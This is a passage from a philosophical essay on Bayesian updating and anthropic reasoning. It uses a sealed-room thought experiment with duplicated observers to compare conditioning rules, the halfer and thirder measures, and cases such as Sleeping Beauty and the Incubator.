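Their overall credence in ten rooms is then the average of c(p), weighted by their posterior for the bias. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) states the same result for identified and unidentified parameters in general. The data can change the weights but not the values of c(p). For Ada, c(p) is 0.5 at every bias, so her credence stays at 0.5 whatever the weights are.

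### When the number of rooms depends on the bias

If c(p) varies with p, the tosses can change a person's credence in ten rooms. Suppose the builder owned two coins, with biases toward heads of 0.65 and 0.35, and used one for the tosses. Two new observers, Gia and Hugo, think each coin equally likely. Gia suspects that the builder saved the heads-favoring coin for large projects, so her credence in ten rooms is 0.9 given that coin and 0.1 given the other. Hugo suspects the same thing less strongly, and his credences are 0.6 and 0.4.

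Before the first toss, both have a credence of 0.5 in ten rooms. They also agree completely about the coin, so they make the same forecasts of the tosses throughout. Their credences in ten rooms depend on how many more heads than tails they have seen:

| Heads minus tails | Credence in the heads-favoring coin | Gia's credence in ten rooms | Hugo's credence in ten rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
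| 1 | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.591 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.600 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Two people who started with the same credence in ten rooms now have different ones because of evidence they share. However, the distance between their joint credences about the coin and the number of rooms is 0.3 at every stage. At first, they disagree about how likely ten rooms are given each coin, but these differences cancel out in their overall credences. As they learn which coin the builder used, their overall credences in ten rooms come to differ too.

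The argument from equal likelihoods applies here to complete hypotheses, which specify both the coin and the number of rooms. "The heads-favoring coin and ten rooms" gives every sequence of tosses the same probability as "the heads-favoring coin and one room", so Gia's odds between these stay at 9:1 forever and Hugo's stay at 3:2. The argument doesn't apply to the number of rooms alone, because Gia gives heads on the first toss a probability of 0.62 if there are ten rooms and 0.38 if there is one.

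San Martín and González would say that Gia has learned nothing about the rooms, because the data have updated only her opinion about the coin. But Florens and Simoni say that data can be informative about an unidentified parameter when the prior links it to an identified one. Gia's new credence is only as well supported as her reason for believing in the link. If she had read the builder's records, she would have learned something useful from the tosses. If she was guessing about the builder's habits, no number of tosses could show that the guess was wrong, since Hugo's different guess fits them equally well.

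Gia could become certain about the number of rooms only if she had begun with an extreme prior, with credence 1 in ten rooms if the builder used the heads-favoring coin and 0 if not. A credence of 0.999 wouldn't be enough, because it would stay at 0.999. Florens and Simoni call this way of achieving identification "completely artificial" in models with finitely many parameters. For example, if Hugo held the opposite extreme prior, tosses that made Gia certain of ten rooms would make him certain of one.

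If the builder had used a new coin every day and chosen it with the same preference each time, Gia could learn the number of rooms from the long-run mix of coins. Each day with a heads-favoring coin would multiply her odds of ten rooms by 9, and each day with the other coin would divide them by 9. The number of rooms would then be identified, because ten rooms and one room would give the complete stream different probabilities. With a single coin, she can use the link between the coin and the number of rooms only once.

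Similar disagreements can arise over questions unrelated to duplicates. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*, show that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can lead to large, permanent disagreements. In their main example, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* presents it, two people want to know whether a state is A or B. They receive a stream of signals, each either a or b. The share of a signals tends to γ if the state is A and to 1 − γ if it is B, but neither person is quite sure what γ is.

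Suppose two people start at 50–50 between A and B. The first puts 99 percent of their credence on values of γ within 0.025 of 0.7, and the second puts 99 percent within 0.025 of 0.8. Each spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over all values from 0 to 1. If the share of a signals tends to 0.7, either the state is A and γ is 0.7, or the state is B and γ is 0.3. Both explanations predict the same signals. The first person considers 0.7 about 2,000 times as plausible as 0.3, and becomes almost certain of A. The second considers the two values equally implausible and stays at 50–50. If the first had been completely certain that γ was 0.7, and the second that it was 0.8, both would have become certain of A.

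### Credible sets, confidence sets and identified sets

Lack of identification also breaks the usual large-sample agreement between Bayesian and frequentist statistics. After many tosses, a Bayesian's 90 percent credible interval for the coin's bias is nearly the same as a frequentist's 90 percent confidence interval. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, analyze how credible and confidence sets differ when the data only narrow a parameter to a range of values.

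The sealed room is an extreme case. A 90 percent credible set contains values to which a person gives a total credence of at least 90 percent. Ben's can contain just the number 1, but Ada's must contain both 1 and 10. A 90 percent confidence set comes from a procedure that includes the true value at least 90 percent of the time, whatever that value is. The tosses have the same distribution whether there is one room or ten, so any such procedure must include 1 and 10 at least 90 percent of the time each, and therefore both together at least 80 percent of the time. Ben's credible set fails this standard because it never includes the true value if there are ten rooms.

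In *Bayesian Inference in a Class of Partially Identified Models*, Kline and Tamer (2016) present a Bayesian method that doesn't rely on the division of credence that the data can't change. They draw conclusions about the identified set, which contains all the parameter values compatible with the distribution of the data, and they need no prior over the values within that set. For the sealed room the identified set is {1, 10}, and Ada and Ben would agree on it from the start. This seems the best way to report what the tosses show, but it doesn't assign a credence to there being ten rooms, so it leaves out the question Ada and Ben disagree about.

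### What it would take to deny a premise

Anyone who thinks that the tosses could eventually bring Ada and Ben together about the rooms has to reject one of the three premises.

Rejecting equal likelihoods means holding that some streams are more probable with ten rooms than with one. The reason might be physical, such as ten screens drawing so much power that they all flicker, or it might have to do with self-location. Dorr and Arntzenius discuss the idea that the more observers there are, the less surprising it is to be one of them. On that basis, Ada might consider "I am seeing these tosses" ten times as probable if ten Adas are seeing them.

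But this would change her odds only once. All ten Adas see every toss, so the factor is 10 after the first toss and still 10 after the millionth. Ada's credence in ten rooms would become 10/11, or about 0.91, and Ben's would become 10/19, or about 0.53. They would then stay 0.38 apart instead of 0.4. Further tosses could reduce the gap only if the likelihood ratio kept changing, and under observer counting it stays at 10 as long as the copies remain perfect.

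Rejecting conditioning is harder to defend. Suppose Ada plans to lower her credence that there are ten rooms from 0.5 to 0.4 after 100 tosses, however they land. Today she would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there are ten rooms. After the tosses she would sell it back for 40 cents, a certain loss of 10 cents. She could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but she would still be planning to change her mind for no reason she now accepts.

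Ada and Ben could also agree to split the difference by both adopting a credence of 0.3. That would end the dispute, but they could have done it before the first toss. If Ada instead treated Ben's opinion as evidence, she would be conditioning on it. His opinion would help her only if he were more likely to doubt that there are ten rooms when there is in fact one, but he has the same opinion in both worlds.

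The premise that there is no outside evidence depends on what we count as part of the stream. It looks like the easiest premise to reject, since someone might push a note under the door. Suppose the note reads "ten rooms" and comes from a source that is right 90 percent of the time, whichever number is true. Ada's credence in ten rooms would rise to 0.9 and Ben's to 0.5. But reading the note is also an experience, so we could count it as part of the stream, which would then no longer have the same probability under both hypotheses. If we define the stream as everything Ada will ever experience, evidence can hardly reach her from outside it, but the premise of equal likelihoods becomes a much stronger claim about the world.

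Evidence might also include more than experience. Dorr and Arntzenius mention views, such as Timothy Williamson's, on which truths about a person's surroundings can be part of their evidence, so two Adas with identical experiences could have different evidence. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what they know, so an Ada in a ten-room world could have "there are ten rooms" as evidence only if she already knew it. It is hard to see how she could know it, since she has no contact with the other nine rooms and would have had the same experiences without them.

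## What an observer learns when others have the same experience

One room and ten rooms seem to give every stream the same probability if a stream is just a sequence of tosses, but we have to check whether the likelihoods are equal under each account of what Ada learns. Suppose there are ten Adas and all their screens show heads. Ada could take her evidence to be that someone sees heads, or that she herself does. For the hotel guest in the red room, the corresponding two propositions supported very different conclusions.

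### Three readings of the evidence

On the first reading, Ada learns only that someone observes x, the run of tosses so far. Hartle and Srednicki treat cosmological data this way, taking "our data" to be everything humanity knows. Other regions of a large universe may contain exactly the same data, and Hartle and Srednicki argue that we know only that at least one region does. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, similarly proposes that people should condition on everything they remember, even the name of their kindergarten teacher, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists".

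One of Neal's examples shows why the apparently irrelevant memories matter. You are one of n volunteers in an experiment, and at first you consider every n from 1 to 20 equally likely. Each volunteer tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition on the fact that some volunteer got this result, n = 20 becomes about 7.4 times as probable as n = 1. If you condition on your full memories as well, the ratio is 20. Each volunteer has only a tiny chance ε of matching your complete description, so the chance that at least one of them does is

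1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε

Neal considers 20 the right ratio, because a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

The approximation holds only while nε is small. When matches are common, the chance of at least one is close to 1, so extra people barely change it. In the sealed room it is exactly 1, since both worlds are certain to contain an Ada. "Someone with Ada's memories sees x" therefore has the same probability with ten rooms as with one. Neal did not intend the rule for such cases, and sets aside universes so large that they probably contain exact duplicates. Dorr and Arntzenius think it is unreasonable to ignore those universes.

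On the second reading, Ada learns that she herself observes x, and she uses the halfer measure, which keeps each world's original weight and divides it equally among the observers there. Dorr and Arntzenius state a general principle for the division, which they call PROPORTION. Let H be a hypothesis about what the world is like, on which the lives of all observers have a finite total length, and let F be a property such as "watching a coin land heads". Then

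P(I am F | H) = the expected share of all observer-time, given H, that observers spend being F

In the sealed room, half of the observers are Adas and half are Bens, whether there is one room or ten. If they all live equally long, the probability of "I am an Ada watching x" is half the probability of x in either world. PROPORTION does not determine how much prior credence each world should have. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that someone could accept PROPORTION and still favor populous worlds in their priors, though halfers do not.

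In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) calculate similarly to the halfer. They multiply the probability that someone with Alice's exact memories exists by the probability that a random draw from all observers would then pick her. If there are n observers and each has a tiny chance ε of being Alice, the product is nε × 1/n = ε, so the population size cancels. The calculation doesn't require anyone to believe that a random draw took place, just as a contestant can give each of three doors a probability of 1/3 without believing that the host chose the winning door at random.

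On the third reading, Ada again learns that she herself observes x, but she uses count weighting. She multiplies each world's probability by the number of observers in it who have her evidence.

### Barlow's probability space

*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) compares the halfer measure and count weighting within ordinary probability theory. Each point in the paper's probability space pairs a possible world with a location in it. A classical observer, who exists outside the experiment whatever happens, is uncertain only about the world, while an insider such as Ada is also uncertain about the location.

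Barlow's names for the two measures come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first waking. Thirders say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, and halfers say 1/2. Barlow writes P_E for the thirder measure, which is count weighting, and P_L for the halfer measure.

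Three principles could connect an insider's credences with those of a classical observer:

- **Indifference.** An insider who learns which rooms have insiders in them gives each of those rooms the same probability of being their own.
- **Equivalent information.** An insider who learns that they are in room k has the same credences about the world as a classical observer who learns that room k has someone in it.
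- **Principal Principle.** An insider who knows nothing about their location has the same credences about the world as a classical observer who knows only that at least one insider exists.

Barlow supports the second principle by imagining that the classical observer telephones room k and someone answers. The two can tell each other everything they know, so it would be odd for them to disagree about the world.

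The three principles are attractive, but they are compatible only if every world with insiders has the same number of insiders. Under a mild technical condition, indifference and equivalent information together determine P_E. The Principal Principle and a slightly stronger form of indifference determine P_L.

The sealed room shows how this works. Suppose room 1 exists in both worlds, and let t be Ada's credence in ten rooms. By indifference, she gives probability t/10 to being in room 1 of ten, and 1 − t to being in the only room there is. A classical observer with Ada's original prior learns nothing from hearing that room 1 has someone in it, so their odds stay at 1:1. By equivalent information, Ada's two probabilities must also be equal:

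t/10 = 1 − t, and so t = 10/11

With P_L, t is 0.5. If Ada then learned that she was in room 1, her credence in ten rooms would fall to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, while the credence of the classical observer on the telephone would still be 1/2. Thirders see this as a serious objection to P_L, but P_E has its own problems. The choice between them affects Ada's initial credence, but not how the tosses later change it.

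### From one toss to the next

Barlow derives a formula for each measure. Let X be the number of insiders in a world, and let Lₓ be the number of them who see x. F is any claim about the world, 1_F equals 1 if F is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the classical observer's expected value. Barlow's Lemma 3.1 is

P_E(F | I see x) = E[1_F Lₓ] / E[Lₓ]

Lemma 3.2, in which the expected values leave out worlds with no insiders, is

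P_L(F | I see x) = E[1_F Lₓ/X] / E[Lₓ/X]

Both proofs add up probabilities room by room. Under P_E, each room with an insider has a weight proportional to the original probability of its world, so adding up the rooms where the insider sees x gives each world a factor of Lₓ, the number of such rooms. Under P_L, a world's original probability is split equally among its rooms with insiders, so the same sum gives a factor of Lₓ/X. On the first reading, where Ada learns only that someone sees x, the formula is P(F | Lₓ ≥ 1).

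Perfect duplicates who watch one stream are an especially simple case. Count only the Adas as insiders, so that X = N. If the tosses begin with x, all the Adas see x and Lₓ = N. Otherwise, none of them do and Lₓ = 0. Ada thinks the tosses are independent of N, so her odds of ten rooms to one after seeing x are:

- Someone observes x: prior odds × P(x) / P(x)
- I observe x, halfer measure: prior odds × [(10/10) × P(x)] / [(1/1) × P(x)]
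- I observe x, count weighting: prior odds × [10 × P(x)] / [1 × P(x)]

P(x) cancels each time, however long x is. The same calculation works for Ben.

| Reading | Factor at the start | Factor for each toss | Ada's credence in ten rooms | Ben's credence in ten rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observes x | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| I observe x, halfer measure | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| I observe x, count weighting | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

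The factor of 10 applies only once, because the same ten Adas see every toss. Suppose they have all seen x. In the ten-room world, the probability that the next toss lands heads is the expected number of Adas who see x followed by heads, divided by the expected number who see x:

[10 × P(x then heads)] / [10 × P(x)] = P(x then heads) / P(x)

The factors of 10 cancel, and the result is the same as in the one-room world. If Ada multiplied by 10 each time, she would reach odds of a million to one after six tosses, just from counting the same people repeatedly.

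Count weighting therefore violates the premise of equal likelihoods only for the evidence Ada has before the first toss, namely that she exists and is watching a screen. The premise holds for every toss.

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, describe learning by grouping together all observers who have exactly the same information. When these observers perform an experiment and get different results, the group splits, and the probability of a result is the fraction of the group who get it. The ten Adas form a group that never splits, because they always get the same results.

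### Jupiter and the red universe

On the first reading, the number of exact copies of our data doesn't matter, so Hartle and Srednicki think those data can't distinguish between models that are both certain to contain them. They also reject reasoning as if we were a random sample of observers, which they call the selection fallacy. Suppose one theory predicts that nine intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere for every human on Earth, and another predicts that none live there. If we were a random draw from the solar system's intelligent beings, our being human would be ten times as probable on the second theory. Hartle and Srednicki object that nobody drew us from a pool, and that it would be absurd to rule out Jovians without looking at Jupiter. In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) agrees that nobody selected us but argues that we may still calculate as if someone had.

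Count weighting also avoids the absurd conclusion. As Garriga and Vilenkin explain, an observer using this method first multiplies the odds of the populous theory by 10, because that theory has ten times as many observers. The observer then learns that they are human and divides the odds by 10. In the sealed room, no later discovery cancels the factor of 10, because no Ada ever learns anything that the other Adas don't.

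The Jupiter example is thus a poor test of the first reading, since people who think that "I" matters can agree with Hartle and Srednicki about it. Their other example, a universe that goes through N cycles, is a better test. Each cycle is either entirely red or entirely blue, and each cycle has probability p of containing an observer, who can see only that cycle's color. On the all-red theory every cycle is red, and on the some-red theory only M are. The two theories are equally probable at first, and we see red.

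On Hartle and Srednicki's reading, our evidence is that at least one observer sees red. If a theory predicts R red cycles, this has probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

Barlow sets N = 1,000 and M = 1, with p very close to 1. Both theories then make it almost certain that someone sees red, so our credence in the some-red theory stays at about 1/2, even though 999 out of 1,000 cycles are blue on that theory.

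Barlow's own method gives a very different answer. The expected number of observers who see red is p on the some-red theory and 1,000p on the all-red theory. By Lemma 3.1, our credence in the some-red theory should be p/(p + 1,000p), or 1/1001. The halfer measure also gives 1/1001, because the expected share of observers who see red is 1/1,000 on the some-red theory and 1 on the all-red theory. The two measures agree here because both theories predict the same number of observers.

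The first reading does better when observers are rare:

| Chance that a cycle contains an observer | Credence in some-red if someone sees red | Credence in some-red if I see red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the universe is unlikely to contain even one observer, let alone two who both see red. Neal's rule requires this situation, in which "someone sees red" is as informative as "I see red".

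Barlow attributes the answer of 1/2 to confusing two events, "we exist and observe red" and "an observer exists somewhere and observes red". *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) draws a similar distinction for Sleeping Beauty, between being awake now and being awake at least once. But Hartle and Srednicki chose the weaker event deliberately, so we need a reason to think it is the wrong one.

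One reason is that seeing red must increase our credence in the all-red theory if seeing blue would reduce it. Otherwise, looking could only ever count against the theory. Let p be 1, and suppose our credence in the theory is 1/2 before we look. Seeing blue would reduce it to 0, but on the first reading, seeing red leaves it at 1/2. If we thought we were equally likely to be in any of the cycles, we would then expect looking to lower our credence to about 1/4 on average. Conditioning on what we ourselves see never lowers our expected credence in this way.

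*Typicality Derived* (Page 2008) identifies the same fault in another way. Suppose two observers each toss two fair coins. The probability that at least one of them gets no heads is 7/16. For exactly one head it is 3/4, and for two heads it is 7/16. These add up to 13/8, which is possible because one observer can get no heads while the other gets two. But a single observer will get exactly one of the three results, so these numbers can't be the probabilities of what that observer will see.

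### Would the rule end experimental science?

In *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), Bousso, Freivogel and Yang object that Hartle and Srednicki's rule "would put an end to experimental science". They imagine two theories about an electron's spin. One gives "up" a small probability ε, and the other gives "down" probability ε. If ε is 1/1,000, measuring the spin once and getting "up" should favor the second theory by 999 to 1.

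On Hartle and Srednicki's rule, what matters is whether any laboratory in the universe gets "up". With L laboratories, the first theory gives this a probability of 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ. The result favors the second theory by 999 to 1 if ours is the only laboratory, by about 500 to 1 if there are two, by 1.6 to 1 if there are a thousand, and hardly at all if there are ten thousand. Nobody knows how many distant laboratories exist, so nobody could tell what an experiment had shown. Bousso and colleagues add that it would be unwise to build a second laboratory, because this would make the results at both less conclusive. (That would be true only if the two never compared results.)

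In Page's version, a billion observers each toss twenty coins. We toss ours and get twenty tails, which has a probability of less than one in a million if the coins are fair. But with a billion observers, someone is almost certain to get twenty tails from fair coins, so under Hartle and Srednicki's rule our result is no evidence that our coins are biased.

Dorr and Arntzenius apply the objection to cosmology. Two theories of a vast universe give different values for a physical constant, which we measure in an experiment. About 1 in 20 of those who perform this experiment get our result if the first theory is true, but about 1 in 1,000 do if the second is. Under PROPORTION, our result multiplies the odds of the first theory over the second by 50. (Dorr and Arntzenius write "twenty", apparently by mistake.) If all we learn is that someone got this result, the odds barely change.

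Hartle and Srednicki can partly answer this objection because they insist that we use all our data, which include much more than one spin measurement. Let δ be the chance that a given laboratory matches ours in every other recorded detail. If Lδ is small, the probability that some laboratory has our complete data is about Lδε on the first theory and Lδ(1 − ε) on the second. The unknown L cancels, so the odds are again 999 to 1. The objection therefore succeeds only for universes large enough to be likely to repeat our complete data, which many cosmologists take seriously.

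Srednicki and Hartle (2009) gave a better reply two years later in *Science in a Very Large Universe*. They accept that in a very large universe we can't compare theories just by asking whether our data exist somewhere. They therefore add a xerographic distribution to each theory, which gives, for each observer in some class, the probability that we are that observer. An experiment then tests the theory and the distribution together. Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, explain why a theory can't provide this distribution by itself. Even a complete deterministic theory, which predicts the future of every copy of our data, doesn't determine which copy is ours.

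If we assume that we are typical of all observers, seeing red favors the all-red theory by 1,000 to 1, just as it does for Barlow. If we assume only that we are typical of the observers who share our data, seeing red has no more effect than it did under the original rule, since everyone in that class sees red. Srednicki and Hartle accept that every laboratory experiment relies on some assumption of typicality. They want scientists to state these assumptions and test them against each other instead of treating one as beyond question.

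This answers the objection that experiments would be pointless, but the proposed way of comparing assumptions has a flaw. Under the some-red theory, assuming we are typical of observers who see red makes it certain that we see red, while assuming we are typical of all observers makes it very unlikely. Our data then favor the narrower assumption by about 1,000 to 1, even though Srednicki and Hartle admit that it explains the data only "trivially". If p is 1, someone who starts with equal credence in the two theories and in the two assumptions will end up with a credence of about 1/3 in the some-red theory, instead of the 1/1001 they would reach by assuming only typicality among all observers.

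Page's principle is that we should choose the set of alternatives before we make the observation, or at least independently of it. This rules out a class that contains only observers who see red, because we can pick it out only after seeing red ourselves. The principle seems right. It only stops us from crediting an assumption with predicting a result that we used to formulate it, and does not require us to be typical in every respect.

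### Exact copies and other observers

Hartle and Srednicki originally claimed that the number of exact copies of our data makes no difference to how well a theory is supported. They also claimed that observers with different data make no difference, so even a theory on which almost everyone sees blue loses no support when we see red. The objections about experiments are all directed at the second claim, and they are convincing.

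The first part, which is the one that applies to the sealed room, is much stronger. All the Adas see the same tosses, so no toss can make an Ada seem more or less typical. Even the choice of xerographic distribution doesn't affect her forecasts. Let ξₖ be the probability that she is in room k. Her forecast of heads is the sum, over all rooms, of ξₖ times the probability that the screen in room k shows heads. That probability is the same in every room and the ξₖ add up to 1, so her forecast equals that probability for every choice of ξ.

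Extra copies can still affect Ada's starting credence. Count weighting favors ten exact copies over one by a factor of 10. The halfer measure can also favor extra copies if they change the mix of observers. Suppose the larger world contained ten Adas but one Ben. By PROPORTION, the probability of being an Ada would be 10/11 in that world and 1/2 in the smaller one. Ada's credence in the larger world would start at about 0.65 instead of 0.5 and stay there.

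In general, suppose a world contains A perfect duplicates of Ada among X observers. Her evidence before the first toss multiplies the world's weight by 1 if she learns only that someone like her exists, by A/X under the halfer measure, and by A under count weighting. None of these factors depends on the tosses. This would change if each room had its own coin, because Lₓ could be any number from 0 to A, and a new toss could count as different evidence under the three readings.

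## Copy counts that leave a trace in the observations

Suppose each room has its own coin, Ada and Ben know all the coins are fair, and each screen shows only its own room's tosses. If there are ten rooms, the ten Adas begin as exact copies, but their experiences start to differ at the first toss. After m tosses, the chance that a given room has produced a particular sequence x is 2^(−m).

If Ada takes her evidence to be only that someone observes x, the tosses now affect her credence in ten rooms. The probability that x appears somewhere is 2^(−m) with one room and 1 − (1 − 2^(−m))^10 with ten, so the likelihood ratio for ten rooms against one is

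[1 − (1 − 2^(−m))^10] / 2^(−m)

| Tosses seen | Likelihood ratio | Ada's credence in ten rooms | Ben's credence in ten rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.666 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 5.90 | 0.855 | 0.396 |
| 5 | 8.70 | 0.897 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 0.909 | 0.525 |
| Limit | 10 | 0.909 | 0.526 |

The ratio can't exceed 10, because the chance that at least one of ten rooms shows x is at most ten times the chance that a given room does. It approaches 10 because two rooms hardly ever share a long sequence. The credences therefore converge to the values that count weighting gives. This does little to close the gap between Ada's and Ben's credences, which grows from 0.4 to 0.48 after one toss and eventually approaches 0.38.

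If Ada's evidence is that she herself observes x, her credence in ten rooms stays the same as the tosses continue. The expected number of Adas who see x is 10 × 2^(−m) with ten rooms and 2^(−m) with one. By Barlow's formulas, the factor in favor of ten rooms is 10 under count weighting and 1 under the halfer measure, before the first toss and after each toss.

The drift is suspicious because it doesn't depend on which sequence Ada sees. Heads would raise her credence in ten rooms, and so would tails. She can work out before the first toss that her credence will climb from 0.5 to about 0.91, so it is hard to see why she should wait to adopt the higher value. Ordinary conditioning rules out such a predictable rise because it makes credence a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The martingale property fails here because "someone sees heads" and "someone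 sees tails" can both be true, and with ten rooms they almost certainly are. Barlow calls such propositions improper conditioning events. Ada knows that she sees heads, but she conditions on the weaker proposition that someone does. The convergence proofs rely on the martingale property, so they don't apply to this drift.

Neal also considers this reasoning invalid. Each volunteer in Neal's coin-tossing experiment had to record some sequence, so which sequence it was shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the number of volunteers. Conditioning on all of one's memories avoids the drift for ordinary people, because their memories are so distinctive that the likelihood ratio is already at its limit before they toss a coin.

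The Adas share all their memories, so for them the drift returns. Neal responds that such cases are unrealistic. Two wakings of the same person would differ in heart rate, or in whether a fly on the wall crawls up or down, and Neal thinks exactly matching experiences may be impossible in principle. That may be true of people, but it doesn't justify the rule when experiences do match.

### Technicolor Beauty

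In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, adds colored paper to the problem. A friend rolls a die and, if the result is odd, puts red paper in Beauty's room on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday. If it is even, the friend reverses the colors. When Beauty wakes, she sees red paper.

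If the coin landed heads, the chance that Beauty would ever wake to red paper was 1/2, because she wakes only on Monday. If it landed tails, she was certain to wake to red on one of the two days. The odds of tails to heads therefore rise to 2:1, and her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Titelbaum doesn't need to assume that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, because Beauty can refer to today as "the red paper day" and compare this description with what she expected on Sunday.

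The papers have the same effect as the separate coins, but all at once. Beauty never sees the same color at both wakings, so the likelihood ratio is immediately 2, the value that count weighting gives. If the friend had chosen the two colors by separate coin tosses, the chance of at least one red waking after tails would have been 3/4, making the ratio 1.5 and Beauty's credence in heads 0.4. Barlow proves that, in general, if two observers in the same world can never see the same thing, conditioning on "someone sees this" gives exactly the same answer as count weighting.

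Titelbaum then argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 even before she looks at the paper, because blue paper would also have reduced it to 1/3 and she knows that she is about to see one color or the other. The paper therefore can't be what makes 1/3 correct, and her credence should also be 1/3 in the original problem, which has no paper.

This argument is a serious objection to a rule that Joseph Halpern proposed. Under that rule, Beauty first conditions on what she has learned about the world, and then divides her credence in each world among the places she might be in it. Her credence in heads is 1/2 when her wakings are indistinguishable and 1/3 once she sees paper of either color. Titelbaum points out that a buzzing fly or an experimenter's cough would have the same effect as the paper.

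Halfers can escape the objection by keeping Beauty's credence at 1/2 throughout. On the halfer measure, "I see red" has probability 1/2 after heads and also after tails, when one of her two wakings is red. Bradley's *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* describes an urn that helps to explain the disagreement. If a coin lands heads, the urn contains one ball, and a second toss decides whether it is large or small. If the coin lands tails, the urn contains one large ball and one small one. Suppose someone takes out a ball and it is large. If they drew it at random, the chance of this was 1/2 either way, so the ball provides no evidence about the coin. If they would have taken a large ball whenever the urn contained one, finding one favors tails by 2 to 1.

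Titelbaum's calculation corresponds to looking for a large ball, and the halfer's to drawing a ball at random. Nobody selected Beauty's present waking by either method, so we can't use the urn to decide which calculation is right. Technicolor Beauty is therefore a strong objection to views on which any distinguishing detail changes the odds, but a weaker one to the halfer measure, on which seeing the colored paper doesn't change them.

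### Learning a room number

Colored papers and separate coins label the observers, but they don't favor either hypothesis once Ada accounts for being the one who sees the label. A room number can favor one of them, because only a world with ten rooms has a room 7.

Dorr and Arntzenius discuss a case of this kind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Incubator. A machine creates an observer in cell 1 of a dungeon with a hundred cells and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates an observer in each of the other 99 cells, and if tails, it does nothing more. You wake in a cell knowing all this, step outside and find that you were in cell 1.

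On the halfer measure, your credence in heads is 1/2 before you step outside. The probability of finding yourself in cell 1 is 1/100 if the coin landed heads and 1 if it landed tails, so your credence in heads then falls to 1/101. With count weighting, your credence starts at 100/101 and falls to 1/2. Someone who conditioned only on "there is an observer in cell 1" would stay at 1/2, since that is true however the coin landed.

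Staying at 1/2 has the same fault as Hartle and Srednicki's answer about the red universe, since any other cell number would have made you certain of heads. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, makes this objection with a smaller version of the case, in which the occupants learn their beard color when the lights come on.

Ada and Ben can run the same kind of test by opening their door and reading the number on it. Any number above 1 makes them both certain that there are ten rooms, which ends their disagreement. If there are ten rooms, this happens in nine of them. The people in the remaining room read the number 1, which counts against the truth:

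| | Ada before | Ada after reading "1" | Ben before | Ben after reading "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer measure | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Count weighting | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

In both rows, seeing the number 1 divides the odds of ten rooms by 10. The two measures agree about the effect of a new observation whenever each hypothesis fixes the total number of observers. Count weighting multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a constant that the halfer measure leaves out, but the observation doesn't change that constant. The factor for the observation depends only on the share of people with your earlier evidence who go on to make it. Halfers and thirders can therefore disagree greatly about the probability of ten rooms and still update their odds by the same factor when they see a door number.

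The two measures also give the same starting odds in the 21-room hotel, because it has 21 guests whether most of its rooms are red or only one is. On either measure, a guest's discovery that their room is red multiplies the odds that the hotel is mostly red by 20. This is also evidence about a count, since it suggests that 20 guests have red rooms, not one. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) gives a smaller example, in which a coin toss determines whether God creates two men with black beards and one with a white beard, or the reverse. A man who sees that his beard is black should have a credence of 2/3 that there are two black beards.

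Neal's method of conditioning on all one's memories also gives a factor of about 20 for the hotel, but Dorr and Arntzenius object that it makes the inference depend on details that intuitively seem irrelevant.

### Changing the mix and copying everyone

The hotel guest learns about a count because the two hypotheses differ in the share of guests who have red rooms. Shares are easier to separate from numbers in Dorr and Arntzenius's example Measuring a Parameter, in which experimenters measure a physical constant. About 1 in 20 experimenters get the result 34.31 if theory T1 is true, and about 1 in 1,000 do if theory T2 is true.

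Suppose that a million people perform the experiment under either theory. One variant of T1 copies every experimenter ten times, whatever result they get. Another copies only the people who get 34.31.

| Hypothesis | Experimenters | Number who get 34.31 | Share who get 34.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| T1 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| T1 with everyone copied | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 5% |
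| T1 with only the 34.31 group copied | 1,450,000 | 500,000 | 34.5% |

As before, getting 34.31 multiplies the odds of T1 over T2 by 50. It also multiplies the odds of the last hypothesis over T1 by 6.9, the ratio of 34.5 percent to 5 percent. But it leaves the odds between T1 and the version with everyone copied unchanged. Count weighting favors that version by a factor of 10 both before and after the measurement.

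The last two hypotheses contain the same number of people who get 34.31, but the result favors only one of them over T1. An observation can therefore provide evidence that people with one's own data are especially common, but not that everyone, including the people with different data, exists in more copies. The sealed room with a single shared coin is an example of everyone existing in more copies, since the ten-room world has ten times as many Adas and ten times as many Bens, and all of them see the same tosses.

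### Records of the number of rooms

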